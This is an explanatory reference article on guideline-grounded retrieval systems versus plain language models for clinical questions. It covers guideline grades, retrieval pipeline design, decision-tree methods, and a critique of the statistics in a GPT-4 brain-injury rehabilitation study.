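# Guideline-grounded AI systems and off-the-shelf language models in clinical decisions: accuracy, explainability and empathy

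## What is a guideline-grounded system, and what is it compared with?

A guideline-grounded system is medical software that combines a language model with a search of clinical practice guidelines. When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant guideline passages, and the model writes its answer from them. An off-the-shelf model, the kind behind ChatGPT, receives only the question and relies on its training to answer it. Researchers have built guideline-grounded systems for oral cancer, heart disease, prostate screening, brain-injury rehabilitation and many other fields. They have mostly studied whether the guidelines improve the answers, and the results depend heavily on what the system is compared with and what task it performs.

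### What a guideline contains

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a medical body recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. The German Cancer Society says on its page *Clinical Practice Guidelines* that guidelines are meant to help doctors and patients decide on appropriate care for a specific health problem. German medical societies classify their guidelines from S1 (recommendations by a group of experts) up to S3, which requires a systematic search of the evidence and a formal procedure for reaching agreement.

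The German Guideline Program in Oncology's *Oral Cavity Cancer* (2021) is an S3 guideline that researchers have used to test language models. Each evidence-based recommendation in it has a level of evidence, which rates the underlying studies on a scale from the Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network. The scale runs from 1++ for the best randomised trials and the reviews that pool them, through 2 for studies that follow or compare groups of patients, to 3 for case reports and case series and 4 for expert opinion. Each of these recommendations also has a grade for the strength of the advice. A is a strong recommendation and uses "shall", B is a weaker one and uses "should", and 0 leaves the choice open and uses "can". Delegates of the medical societies vote on every recommendation, and agreement above 95% counts as strong consensus. Recommendations based on the group's own judgement instead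 of a systematic search are marked as expert consensus and have no grade, so only the verb indicates their strength.

One might expect good evidence to earn an A and poor evidence a 0. Three recommendations on imaging from the same guideline show otherwise:

| Recommendation | Grade | Evidence level | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT in advanced cancer (stage III or IV), to rule out tumours in the lung | A ("shall") | 3 | Strong consensus |
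| CT or MRI to determine how far the tumour extends locally | B ("should") | 3 | Strong consensus |
| PET-CT for a suspected recurrence that CT or MRI could not settle | 0 ("can") | 3 | Strong consensus |

All three rows have the same evidence level and strength of vote, but their grades differ. *Flying blind?*, a 2025 review of guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases, found no direct evidence for 20 German recommendations of the highest strength. Specialists can misread the grades too. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested models on the oral cancer guideline and described its grade A as resting on high-quality evidence, which is not true of the chest CT recommendation.

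The English wording of grades is also inconsistent across guidelines. "Should" marks grade B in the oral cancer guideline but grade A in the *German guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of squamous-cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma* of the oesophagus, which come from the same programme and use "ought to" for grade B. Grades also change when committees revise a guideline. *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* (2016) gives the example of sudden hearing loss, for which a new review of the literature changed high-dose steroids from a "must" to a "should".

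A committee chooses the grade, so nobody can work it out from the medical facts. A language model either has the committee's text or has to produce a letter grade without it.

### How a language model answers from training

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. After each wrong prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Only the weights remain after training. The model composes an answer word by word from the patterns they encode, without consulting any documents.

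Off-the-shelf language models can repeat medical conclusions that are out of date. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, reviewers thought the trials were too weak to show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little and with more resistant bacteria as a result. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, gave the outdated conclusion on 39.4% of the 512 questions. Vladika and colleagues suspect that this is because older conclusions are repeated more often in training text. In the training text of OLMo 2, which its developers publish, older reviews appear more often than newer ones because they have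 had longer to spread across the web.

Newer models do better, but they still sometimes choose outdated recommendations. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the current guideline and another matched an earlier version. GPT-5, answering from training, chose the current option 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, rather than dropping sharply at the date when the training text ends, so a later training date would probably not solve the problem by itself.

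The other familiar failure is hallucination, in which a model invents a statement or contradicts the reference source. Studies define and count hallucinations differently, so their rates are hard to compare. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of medical reasoning models, lists wrong drug doses, made-up diseases and citations of nonexistent research. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing.

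Asking such a model for its sources does not solve this. *Med-V1* (2026) introduces a small model that checks whether a paper supports a claim, and tests it on GPT-5's answers to 40 medical questions. GPT-5 was told to cite papers by their number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Even when the number led to a real paper, that paper failed to support the claim 85.7% of the time.

### What retrieval changes

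Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes a model's input without changing its weights. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input along with the question. In a guideline-grounded system, the collection is one or more guidelines.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with stage III cancer of the tongue needs a chest CT, and how strong the recommendation is. An off-the-shelf model was probably trained on many papers about this, with conflicting conclusions. The background section of the German guideline cites researchers who found a second tumour in the lung in fewer than 4% of new patients and doubted that routine chest CT was worthwhile, and others who want the scan for every patient with a head and neck tumour. A model may well blend these views into "yes, usually", which is reasonable advice, but it can only give a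 plausible letter grade for the strength of the recommendation.

In the guideline-grounded system, the search should return recommendation 6.13, the first row of the table above. The model can then use that text to write that doctors shall perform a chest CT in stage III or IV disease (grade A, evidence level 3). It can also cite the recommendation number so that the doctor can check the answer against the guideline.

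A grounded system can still give a wrong or outdated answer. The search may return a neighbouring recommendation, which says doctors "can" use PET-CT to look for distant metastases in locally advanced tumours. The answer would then give a weaker recommendation about a different scan. The model may also drop the words "stage III or IV" and recommend the scan to everyone. Even an answer that matches the guideline may be outdated if the guideline is. The German programme planned to revise this one by 2024, but Vollmer and colleagues worked with the 2021 version in 2025 and 2026.

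Models sometimes mishandle text they have been given. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 real revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but only 77.9% of its answers included the whole revision. The rest left something out, such as a restriction on who should get the treatment. In a separate sample of 300 answers, two clinicians judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. The models did not have to search for the evidence, so a working system would have retrieval errors as well.

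Developers often call their systems "agents", meaning language models that work through several steps or tools, with the output of one step feeding the next. Some agents decide for themselves what to look up and when to stop. Many others follow a fixed sequence of model calls, in which one call drafts an answer and another checks it, in the same order for every question. Letting a system run its own searches does not always improve accuracy. When Guan and colleagues gave models agent tools that run their own searches, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.15% to a gain of 14.14%.

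### Four things to compare it with

Only a comparison between a guideline-grounded system and the same model without the guideline isolates the effect of retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues ran five models both ways under the same instructions, so any difference within a pair comes from the retrieved text. However, this comparison does not show whether another tool would serve a hospital better. It also favors the grounded system, because the questions and reference answers usually come from the guideline that system is given. Vollmer and colleagues concede that better results for the grounded system are unsurprising, and emphasize how much the improvement varies between models.

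Many studies compare the grounded system with a general model other than the one it is built on. In their first round, Vollmer and colleagues compared GPT-5, given the guideline, with four models that were not given it, one of them a fairly small model from the French company Mistral. Any gap in performance therefore combines the effect of the guideline with whatever advantage GPT-5 already had. Buyers can use this design to find out which of the available options gives the best answers today, but not why, and the ranking goes out of date when a developer releases the next model.

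Commercial medical tools are even harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions*, Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) compared eight products, including OpenEvidence, on twelve questions about treatment, causes and prognosis. The comparison shows what customers get and can rank the products, but it cannot show whether retrieval helps because all eight use it. Outsiders also rarely know which model or documents a product uses, and the company may change either without notice.

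The last comparison is with clinicians. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 35 studies, reports that 95.5% of a urology system's answers agreed with the guideline on prostate-cancer blood testing. Junior clinicians scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% with the documents open. The open-document score is the fairer comparison because the system had the documents too, but many studies omit this test. Comparing a tool with clinicians shows whether it outperforms the people it might assist, at least those of that seniority on that kind of question. It doesn't show what happens when a clinician uses the tool, or how well the model would have scored without the guideline.

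### Four kinds of task

The term "clinical decisions" covers tasks of very different difficulty. The simplest is recalling a guideline's recommendation, for example on chest CT, and its grade. A high score on the question set of Vollmer and colleagues mostly reflects this kind of recall, because 44% of the items ask for facts from the guideline and 34% for grades and evidence levels. Only 12% require the model to combine several parts of the guideline into a decision, and 10% are vignettes, which are short written patient cases.

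An answer to a patient's question has to be correct and also make sense to a worried person without medical training. Choosing treatment means matching the patient to a recommendation and noticing when the patient does not fit it. Under the oral cancer guideline, the treating doctor must find a treatment suited to the individual and should record the reasons for any departure from the guideline.

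In diagnosis, the doctor starts from symptoms and has to find the disease, while most of a treatment guideline applies once the disease is known. So it is less obvious what a system should search for in diagnosis than in treatment.

Most of the evidence concerns recall, patients' questions and the choice of treatment, and little of it concerns diagnosis. Patel and colleagues found that studies of retrieval concentrate on answering guideline questions and using the literature to support decisions. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 22 were computer benchmarks with no clinic involved. Retrieval also does not always improve accuracy on real cases. In one of the evaluations they reviewed, which used 2,000 cases from a hospital database, the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval was more accurate overall than its counterpart with retrieval.

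### Three claims

Advocates of guideline grounding claim that it makes answers more accurate and more explainable. In nearly all studies, "more accurate" means closer to a reference answer, often one that the researchers took from the same guideline. Advocates call the answers more explainable because a reader can trace them to a numbered recommendation. It is harder to establish whether a quoted passage also shows why the model gave that advice to that patient.

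The third claim is that the answers are more empathetic, but it is far from clear how guidelines would make them so. Guidelines are written for clinicians, using "shall" and "should", and the German programme publishes a separate lay version of its oral cancer guideline for patients.

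## How does such a system turn a guideline into an answer?

A guideline-grounded system prepares its guideline once, by extracting the text from the file, splitting it into passages and indexing them. For each question, it searches the index and ranks the results, and the model answers from the few highest-ranked passages. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so a table garbled during preparation can cause wrong answers for as long as the system is in use.

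Vollmer and colleagues released the code, settings and search logs of the pipeline they built for the German oral cancer guideline. The pipeline has a common design and serves as the example here.

### Preparing the guideline

Most guidelines are PDF files. A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but often not which heading or table column it belongs to. Vollmer and colleagues extracted the text with PyMuPDF, a free software library. This kind of extraction works well for paragraphs but is less reliable for tables, whose cells can come out as a string of numbers without column names, and for flowcharts, whose arrows are drawings, not text. A flowchart showing which patients get follow-up and which get radiotherapy may come out as a few unconnected labels.

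The remedies take a lot of work. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation* describes a hepatitis C system whose developers turned the guideline's drug-interaction tables into text lists by hand. Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*, kept each table whole and had an image-reading model describe the flowcharts in words, but they still had to correct extraction errors manually. Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support*, avoided text extraction by storing 7,001 guideline pages as pictures. Their system searches these and shows the relevant ones to the model. This preserves the layout, but the model has to interpret the flowcharts itself.

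After extraction, the software splits the text into passages. Vollmer and colleagues used passages of about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), split along the document's structure. Neighbouring passages share 64 tokens, so a short sentence at a boundary still appears whole in one of them. Passage size is a compromise. A very short passage might contain the advice to perform a chest CT but not the words "stage III or IV". A very long one covers several topics, so it is harder to match to a question about one of them.

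Accuracy also depends on where the text is split. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compares four splitting methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery, with the rest of the system unchanged. Splitting at a fixed number of characters did worst, and adapting the splits to changes of topic did best, though only half the answers with the best method were fully accurate.

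Tables also need special treatment, because splitting a guideline into passages can separate a dose from its column header. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, stored each table row as its own passage with the headers attached, and tested the method with 199 questions on 26 guidelines. For questions about tables, the correct item was among the first five results 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when the software indexed each item on the page without its context. For questions about ordinary text, their method did worse (43.6% against 53.5%) because it combined several paragraphs into one passage. It found the correct item for only 2 of the 15 flowchart questions, partly because Lin and Du converted the flowcharts in only one guideline.

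### Searching by meaning and by keyword

To search by meaning, the system uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every passage in advance and one for each question as it arrives. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. A doctor who asks about a "lung scan" can find a recommendation on "chest CT" this way.

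This search can retrieve the wrong recommendation because recommendations on related procedures also have similar vectors. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on German stroke and carotid artery guidelines in which some answers were wrong because the search confused carotid artery surgery with stenting.

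Keyword search usually uses BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding an exact drug name but poor at recognising a synonym.

Vollmer and colleagues run both searches, and some evidence supports this. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners* (2026) reports a test on 3,986 biomedical questions in which keyword search alone found 80.6% of the relevant documents within its first 200 results and meaning search about 83%. Together they found 99.3%.

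However, that test involved a large research literature and long lists of results, and the benefit is less clear when a system needs only a few passages from a guideline. When Lin and Du used their own passages, searching by meaning alone put the right page in the first five results for 90.9% of questions, slightly more than the 87.9% for both searches combined. Vach and colleagues found keyword search about as good as the embedding model that Vollmer and colleagues use (82.0% and 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance). But this comparison probably favoured keyword search, because a language model had written each question from the passage the search was supposed to find.

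### Merging and reranking

The two searches produce two ranked lists, and the system has to combine them. Adding up the scores would not work well because, as *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) points out, keyword scores and similarity scores have different ranges. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the lists:

score = sum of 1/(60 + rank), over the lists in which the passage appears

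| Passage | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| C | 2 | not found | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

Passage B wins even though neither search ranked it first. This is due to the constant 60, a customary value that *Self-MedRAG* (2026) also uses. Without the constant, A would score 1.10 and B only 0.67. The constant reduces the advantage of ranking first, so agreement between the searches counts for more.

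The method penalises a passage that only one search can find. Passage C might be the only one to mention a rare drug, but it would rank below a passage that came 20th in both lists and so scored 0.0250.

Reranking can correct such mistakes as long as the passage is among the candidates. Vollmer and colleagues pass the top 20 to a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. They keep the five passages with the highest scores. Processing the question and passage together allows a finer comparison than vectors do, because the system computed each passage's vector before it had the question. It is also much slower, so systems usually do it only for a shortlist.

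Reranking does not always help. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* found that fusion followed by reranking did worse than either step alone. Vague questions about symptoms brought up general passages on subjects such as diet and stress, and the reranker often moved these up the list.

The standard measure of the whole search is recall@k, the share of questions for which the passage with the answer is among the first k results. Vollmer and colleagues' pipeline reached a recall@5 of 92%, judged against their own record of which guideline section answers each question. In the remaining 8% of cases, the model had to answer without the text it needed. Recall@5 does not penalize irrelevant passages, so a search that returns one useful passage and four useless ones still counts as a success.

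### From passages to an answer

The software now adds the five passages, about 2,000 tokens in total, to the prompt. The system in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* adds far more, with 20 passages of up to about 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 41,000 tokens in total. Radke and colleagues found that answers were incomplete when the model received too few passages, and that it could overlook important material in the middle when it received too many.

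The model may not use the right passage even when it is in the prompt. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a system that searched research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and guidelines. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant ones, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. A current guideline system would probably do better, because a single guideline contains much less irrelevant material than that collection and GPT-4o is now an old model.

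Retrieval seems to cause more errors than generation when the collection is small. The four grounded models that Vach and colleagues tested gave 50 wrong answers in total. One of the researchers traced 40 to retrieval problems, including unreadable tables and information scattered across the document. Another 8 came from faulty reasoning about adequate passages, such as misreading the age limits for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain, and 2 came from unclear questions. The system searched only by meaning, with no keyword search or reranker, so it was more likely to make retrieval errors than the pipeline of Vollmer and colleagues.

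Some systems filter the retrieved pages before the model answers. In Chen and colleagues' system, GPT-5.2 classifies each page as relevant or irrelevant and discards the irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues found that a similar filter, combined with rewriting the question to suit the search, improved GPT-4o's results by 3.4% and 6.6% on two of the harder sets of exam questions. A filter can also discard an important page. If too little evidence remains, Chen and colleagues' system answers from the model's training, and a doctor needs to know when this has happened.

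In the last step, the model cites its sources. It can attach the wrong recommendation number to a correct statement, or cite a section that the search never returned. Vollmer and colleagues log every retrieved passage so that software can check the citations against the log. The share of citations that the software could trace to a retrieved passage, called groundedness, ranged from 51% to 89% depending on the model.

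### Uploading the guideline to a custom chatbot

Building such a pipeline takes programming. It is easier to upload the guideline to a commercial chatbot, as Vollmer and colleagues did in their first round. They used OpenAI's GPT Builder to make a custom version of ChatGPT, gave it the 156-page PDF, switched off web browsing and told it to look up the relevant sections and cite them. A hospital department could do the same in an afternoon. An automated judge rated the custom chatbot's answers about as accurate as those from GPT-5 with the open pipeline (4.58 versus 4.48 out of 5), and the difference could be due to chance.

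The chatbot runs its own search of an uploaded document, so the model may not process all of it for every question. OpenAI does not disclose how the search works. When an answer is wrong, the user cannot tell whether the search missed the passage or the model misread it. As with other commercial tools, the search may change without notice. This may be acceptable for a department that wants a quick reference tool, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who has to investigate errors.

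### Copying guideline lines instead of rewriting them

In all the designs above, the model paraphrases the guideline and may change a dose or drop a condition. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to prevent this. The model first picks the guideline that fits the question. It then receives the full text with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, which ordinary software prints. The answer cannot contain invented text, but the model may still select the wrong lines or too few of them.

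Ive and colleagues used short emergency guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), longer cancer guidelines from the Somerset NHS trust, and national guidelines for England from NICE. They compared the system's answers with reference answers word by word. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the system included, and precision is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference answer. On the 96 UCLH questions, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, line selection had 94% recall and 54% precision. When the model copied out sentences instead, it had 83% recall and 79% precision.

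Three clinicians also rated the UCLH answers for completeness. They compared line selection with a version that copies the smallest safe set of sentences:

| Rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Line selection looks like the better choice for emergency guidelines because a major omission is usually more dangerous than some surplus text, but much of the difference between the methods comes from their prompts. The line-selection prompt had the model include as many relevant lines as possible, plus any it was unsure about, while the prompts for the two copying methods called for as little text as possible. A copying prompt that called for more text might have done as well.

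The surplus also grows with the length of the guideline. On the NICE documents, which average about 5,200 words, GPT-5-mini selected 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. Results on these long documents usually improved when the model first drafted an answer from memory and then looked for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it. This method recovered 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 94% for line selection.

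Ive and colleagues did not test a system that rewrites freely, so their results do not measure how many errors line selection prevents. They also left out tables and flowcharts. One answer about when a patient with a kidney stone can go home lacked the criteria for the stone's size and position because they were in a separate table.

### Turning the guideline into a decision tree

Many guidelines are already close to a set of rules, such as performing a chest CT if the cancer is stage III or IV. Some developers therefore convert the guideline into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. In *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a language model builds the tree from the guideline text or a flowchart. For each patient, a program works through the tree and asks a language model one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap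 headache (a severe one that peaks within seconds). When a rule requires a count, such as at least two of three migraine symptoms, the model judges each symptom separately and the program counts how many are present. The program also logs every question and answer, so a clinician can see where a decision went wrong.

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on 323 invented patient cases, using guidelines for headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. The system identified every patient who needed a referral, but a program that always answered "refer" would have done the same. All 99 back-pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases needed a referral. The headache set had 30 patients who did not need one, and the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred more than two-thirds of them. Its F1 score on that set, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90, compared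 with 0.87 for always answering "refer".

Choosing the correct action for each patient was harder, with F1 scores of 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. The prostate guideline relies on laboratory thresholds, which leave little room for interpretation. In the headache cases, the system often mishandled statements that a symptom was absent. Because the tree's first questions cover the most urgent conditions, one mistaken "yes" could end the process early with an unnecessary emergency referral.

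Deng and colleagues had a model write the cases from the trees, so an error in a tree would not have shown up in the scores. They also did not test GPT-4o without a tree. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) provides that comparison for a similar method, on 347 cases of kidney cysts, thyroid nodules and masses near the ovary. GPT-4o chose the correct category or action in 51.9% of cases on its own, 80.1% with retrieval and 82.7% with a decision graph, which is a tree whose branches can rejoin. The graph led retrieval by nine cases. It did better than retrieval on thyroid nodules (79.6% against 67.0%), where the category depends on several features at once, and worse on masses near the ovary (78.6% against 84.6%).

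The best result, 90.8%, came from combining the graph with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing text. Jev scored 57.3% without the graph. Zhou and Chen did not test Jev with ordinary retrieval, so the improvement may come from access to the guideline as much as from the graph.

The conversion itself can introduce errors. Deng and colleagues selected the relevant text by hand for two of their guidelines and checked every tree, and found that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a rule required. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) examined how to convert a full prostate guideline, whose decision paths run across many pages. Existing methods recovered only 16.1% of the correct links between steps. Converting the document section by section and then joining the parts raised this to 87.5%, but 31% of the links in the finished graph were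 wrong. Unlike a failed search, which affects one question, a wrong link affects every patient who reaches it.

A tree is also limited to the decisions its developers built into it. It can recommend a chest CT for stage III cancer, but it cannot give the strength of that recommendation unless someone has stored the grade, and it cannot answer a patient who asks what the scan involves.

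## What did the brain-injury rehabilitation study find, and does its result hold?

One early study of GPT-4 reported that guideline grounding improved accuracy, explainability and empathy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-agents based on medical guidelines can improve the responsiveness and explainability*, compared GPT-4 alone with a guideline-grounded system built from it, on questions about rehabilitation after traumatic brain injury. For 20 of the 30 questions, three raters preferred the grounded system's answers. The published statistics overstate this evidence because the statistical test counted every question twice. The differences in explainability and empathy are much too large to be chance, but the raters could tell which system had written each answer, and the answers from GPT-4 alone were very short.

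### Five agents and one document

The grounded system drew on a single document, the 2017 *Expert Consensus on Early Rehabilitation Management of Severe Craniocerebral Trauma in China*. A clinician with 14 years of experience searched a Chinese guideline database and chose it as the best match for brain-injury rehabilitation in China. It also covers traditional Chinese medicine. Its title indicates that it is about early rehabilitation after severe injuries, but the test questions covered various stages of recovery, so some probably fell outside its scope.

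The system is a fixed sequence of GPT-4 calls, which Li and colleagues call agents:

1. The first agent sorts the document into topics and subtopics and stores the text under each one. It runs only once.
2. The second agent looks for the user's question among the subtopics and returns the text stored there.
3. The third agent checks whether that text is relevant to the question. If it is not, the agent outputs "No".
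4. The fourth agent writes an answer from the question and the text.
5. The fifth agent compares the answer with the guideline, states whether it is correct, and prints it together with the guideline text it relates to.

This is a search by topic, unlike Vollmer and colleagues' pipeline, which ranks passages by similarity and shared words. It depends heavily on the first agent, because if that agent files a fact under an unexpected subtopic, the second agent may miss it every time someone asks about it. A developer today could probably skip the search, because the consensus is only nine journal pages long and a current model can read all of it along with the question.

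For the comparison, the researchers sent the same questions to GPT-4 through the same programming interface, with no guideline and no further steps.

### Where the questions came from

Two clinicians collected 300 Chinese questions about brain-injury rehabilitation from two public datasets and a medical website, and a program picked 30 of them at random. Li and colleagues describe all 300 as real questions from exchanges between doctors and patients, but that is doubtful for one of the datasets, which is part of a collection assembled by a different team. In *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain that they used templates to generate that dataset's 798,444 questions from medical databases. For example, a template might ask for the treatment of a named disease, with the database entry as the answer. The brain-injury study does not report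 how many questions came from each source, so the share written by actual patients is unknown.

The clinicians kept only questions that a medical expert had already answered. They excluded those with inadequate answers that sent the patient back to a hospital, those about severe complications in organs such as the heart or kidneys, and those that raised ethical or legal problems. These rules make the test simpler than clinical practice, where patients recovering from a brain injury often have other serious illnesses and the best advice is sometimes to see a doctor in person.

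### What the raters preferred

A chief physician, a senior physician and a nurse rated the answers. Each had more than ten years of clinical practice. For each question, they first chose the better of the two answers, which was the study's main measure. They then scored accuracy from 0 to 5, and completeness, explainability and empathy from 0 to 3. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation after the ± sign to show how widely the scores vary.

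| Measure | Grounded system | GPT-4 alone | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, out of 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| Accuracy (0–5) | 3.80 ± 1.02 | 3.20 ± 0.96 | 0.023 |
| Completeness (0–3) | 2.00 ± 0.87 | 1.70 ± 0.79 | 0.213 |
| Explainability (0–3) | 2.79 ± 0.45 | 1.07 ± 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Empathy (0–3) | 2.63 ± 0.57 | 1.08 ± 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Average length in words | 371 | 57 | – |
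| Average time in seconds | 54.05 | 9.66 | – |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The grounded system did significantly better on everything except completeness.

Accuracy improved modestly, by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Explainability and empathy each rose by more than 1.5 points on a three-point scale, bringing the grounded system close to the maximum on both. The system also wrote more than six times as many words as GPT-4. Its fifth agent produced the largest part of this text, so much of the extra length is quoted guideline passages and the system's assessment of its own answer.

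### Three of the answers

Li and colleagues print three of the questions in full, in English translation. The first asks when a patient with a brain injury should have hyperbaric oxygen therapy, which means breathing oxygen in a pressurised chamber. GPT-4 answered within 24 to 48 hours of the injury. The grounded system recommended starting early, but only if the patient's vital signs are stable and there is no active bleeding in the skull, severe lung injury or leak of the fluid around the brain, among other conditions. It then quoted the passage it had used. The guideline made a real difference here, because a clinician who followed GPT-4's answer could have treated a patient whom the consensus excludes.

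The second question is what to do if the patient can't read. GPT-4 suggested an assessment by a speech-language specialist, reading aids and cognitive training. The grounded system suggested pictures, gestures, electronic voice devices, music therapy, electrical brain stimulation, drugs and acupuncture. The passages it quoted are about aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and mostly describe benefits for speech, such as naming objects. They do not mention pictures or voice devices. The fifth agent still judged the answer "correct and appropriate". GPT-4's shorter answer arguably fits the question better.

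The third question was whether patients with deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg, can still do rehabilitation training. GPT-4 replied only "Yes". The grounded system found nothing in the consensus and answered, "I am sorry, I do not have any relevant reference content". It advised the user to consult a doctor or rehabilitation therapist.

Neither answer is good. The clot may break loose and block an artery in the lungs. *The Role of Physical Therapists in the Management of Individuals at Risk* (Hillegass, Lukaszewicz and Puthoff, 2021), a US guideline, recommends getting these patients moving once their anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, has reached an effective level. It advises against moving them before any treatment has started. "Yes" is therefore right for many treated patients but dangerous for an untreated one. The question is harder after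 a brain injury, because a high risk of bleeding is the main reason to withhold anticoagulants.

Li and colleagues consider such replies a strength of the grounded system, because it replied that it had no answer instead of inventing one. That is better than a made-up recommendation, but the question did have an answer. The clinicians had kept only questions that an expert had answered, and their rules should have removed those where the expert merely sent the patient to a hospital. The fifth agent still rated the reply "appropriate" and repeated the apology where the guideline text should have appeared.

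### Thirty choices counted as sixty

To test whether the 20 to 10 preference could be due to chance, Li and colleagues used a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from the counts one would expect if there were no difference. They report a chi-square of 6.667, which results from the following table:

| | Preferred | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded system | 20 | 10 |
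| GPT-4 alone | 10 | 20 |

If the systems were equally good, one would expect 15 in each of the four cells. Each count is off by 5, so the calculation is:

chi-square = 4 × 5² / 15 = 6.667

However, the second row adds no information to the first, because when the raters preferred the grounded answer to a question, they did not prefer GPT-4's. The raters made 30 choices, but the test counts them as 60 independent observations.

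*Operating with Data*, a statistics tutorial for heart surgeons, covers the same problem using the example of 36 patients who each had both a CT and an MRI scan. The ordinary chi-square test doesn't account for the two sets of results coming from the same patients, so the tutorial recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two methods disagree. For a series of choices between two options, the exact form of this test is the sign test. *Distribution-free Bayesian analyses with the DFBA statistical package* explains that the sign test starts by assuming that each option wins half the time.

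The following is this reference's own calculation from the published counts. If the two systems were equally good, each question would be like the toss of a fair coin. Thirty tosses can turn out in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 ways, and 53,009,102 of these have 20 or more heads:

probability of 20 or more out of 30 = 53,009,102 / 1,073,741,824 = 0.0494

A preference of 20 or more for GPT-4 would have been just as surprising, so a two-sided test doubles this probability:

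p = 2 × 0.0494 = 0.099

The correct p-value is therefore about 0.10, ten times the published figure and above the usual 0.05 threshold. McNemar's formula also gives a non-significant result, with a chi-square of (20 − 10)² / 30 = 3.33, exactly half the published value, and a p-value of 0.07, or 0.10 with the usual correction for small samples.

Li and colleagues chose a two-sided test. A one-sided test gives a p-value just under 0.05, but using one would mean assuming that access to a guideline can only help. Grounding can also make answers worse, for example when the system declines to answer a question that the model could have handled by itself.

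The best estimate is that the raters would prefer the grounded system on two-thirds of such questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 83%, so the p-value of 0.10 does not show that the two systems are equally good. One more preference for the grounded system, 21 out of 30, would have lowered the p-value to 0.04. The study was too small for its main question, because even if the true preference were two-thirds, a study with 30 questions would reach significance less than half the time.

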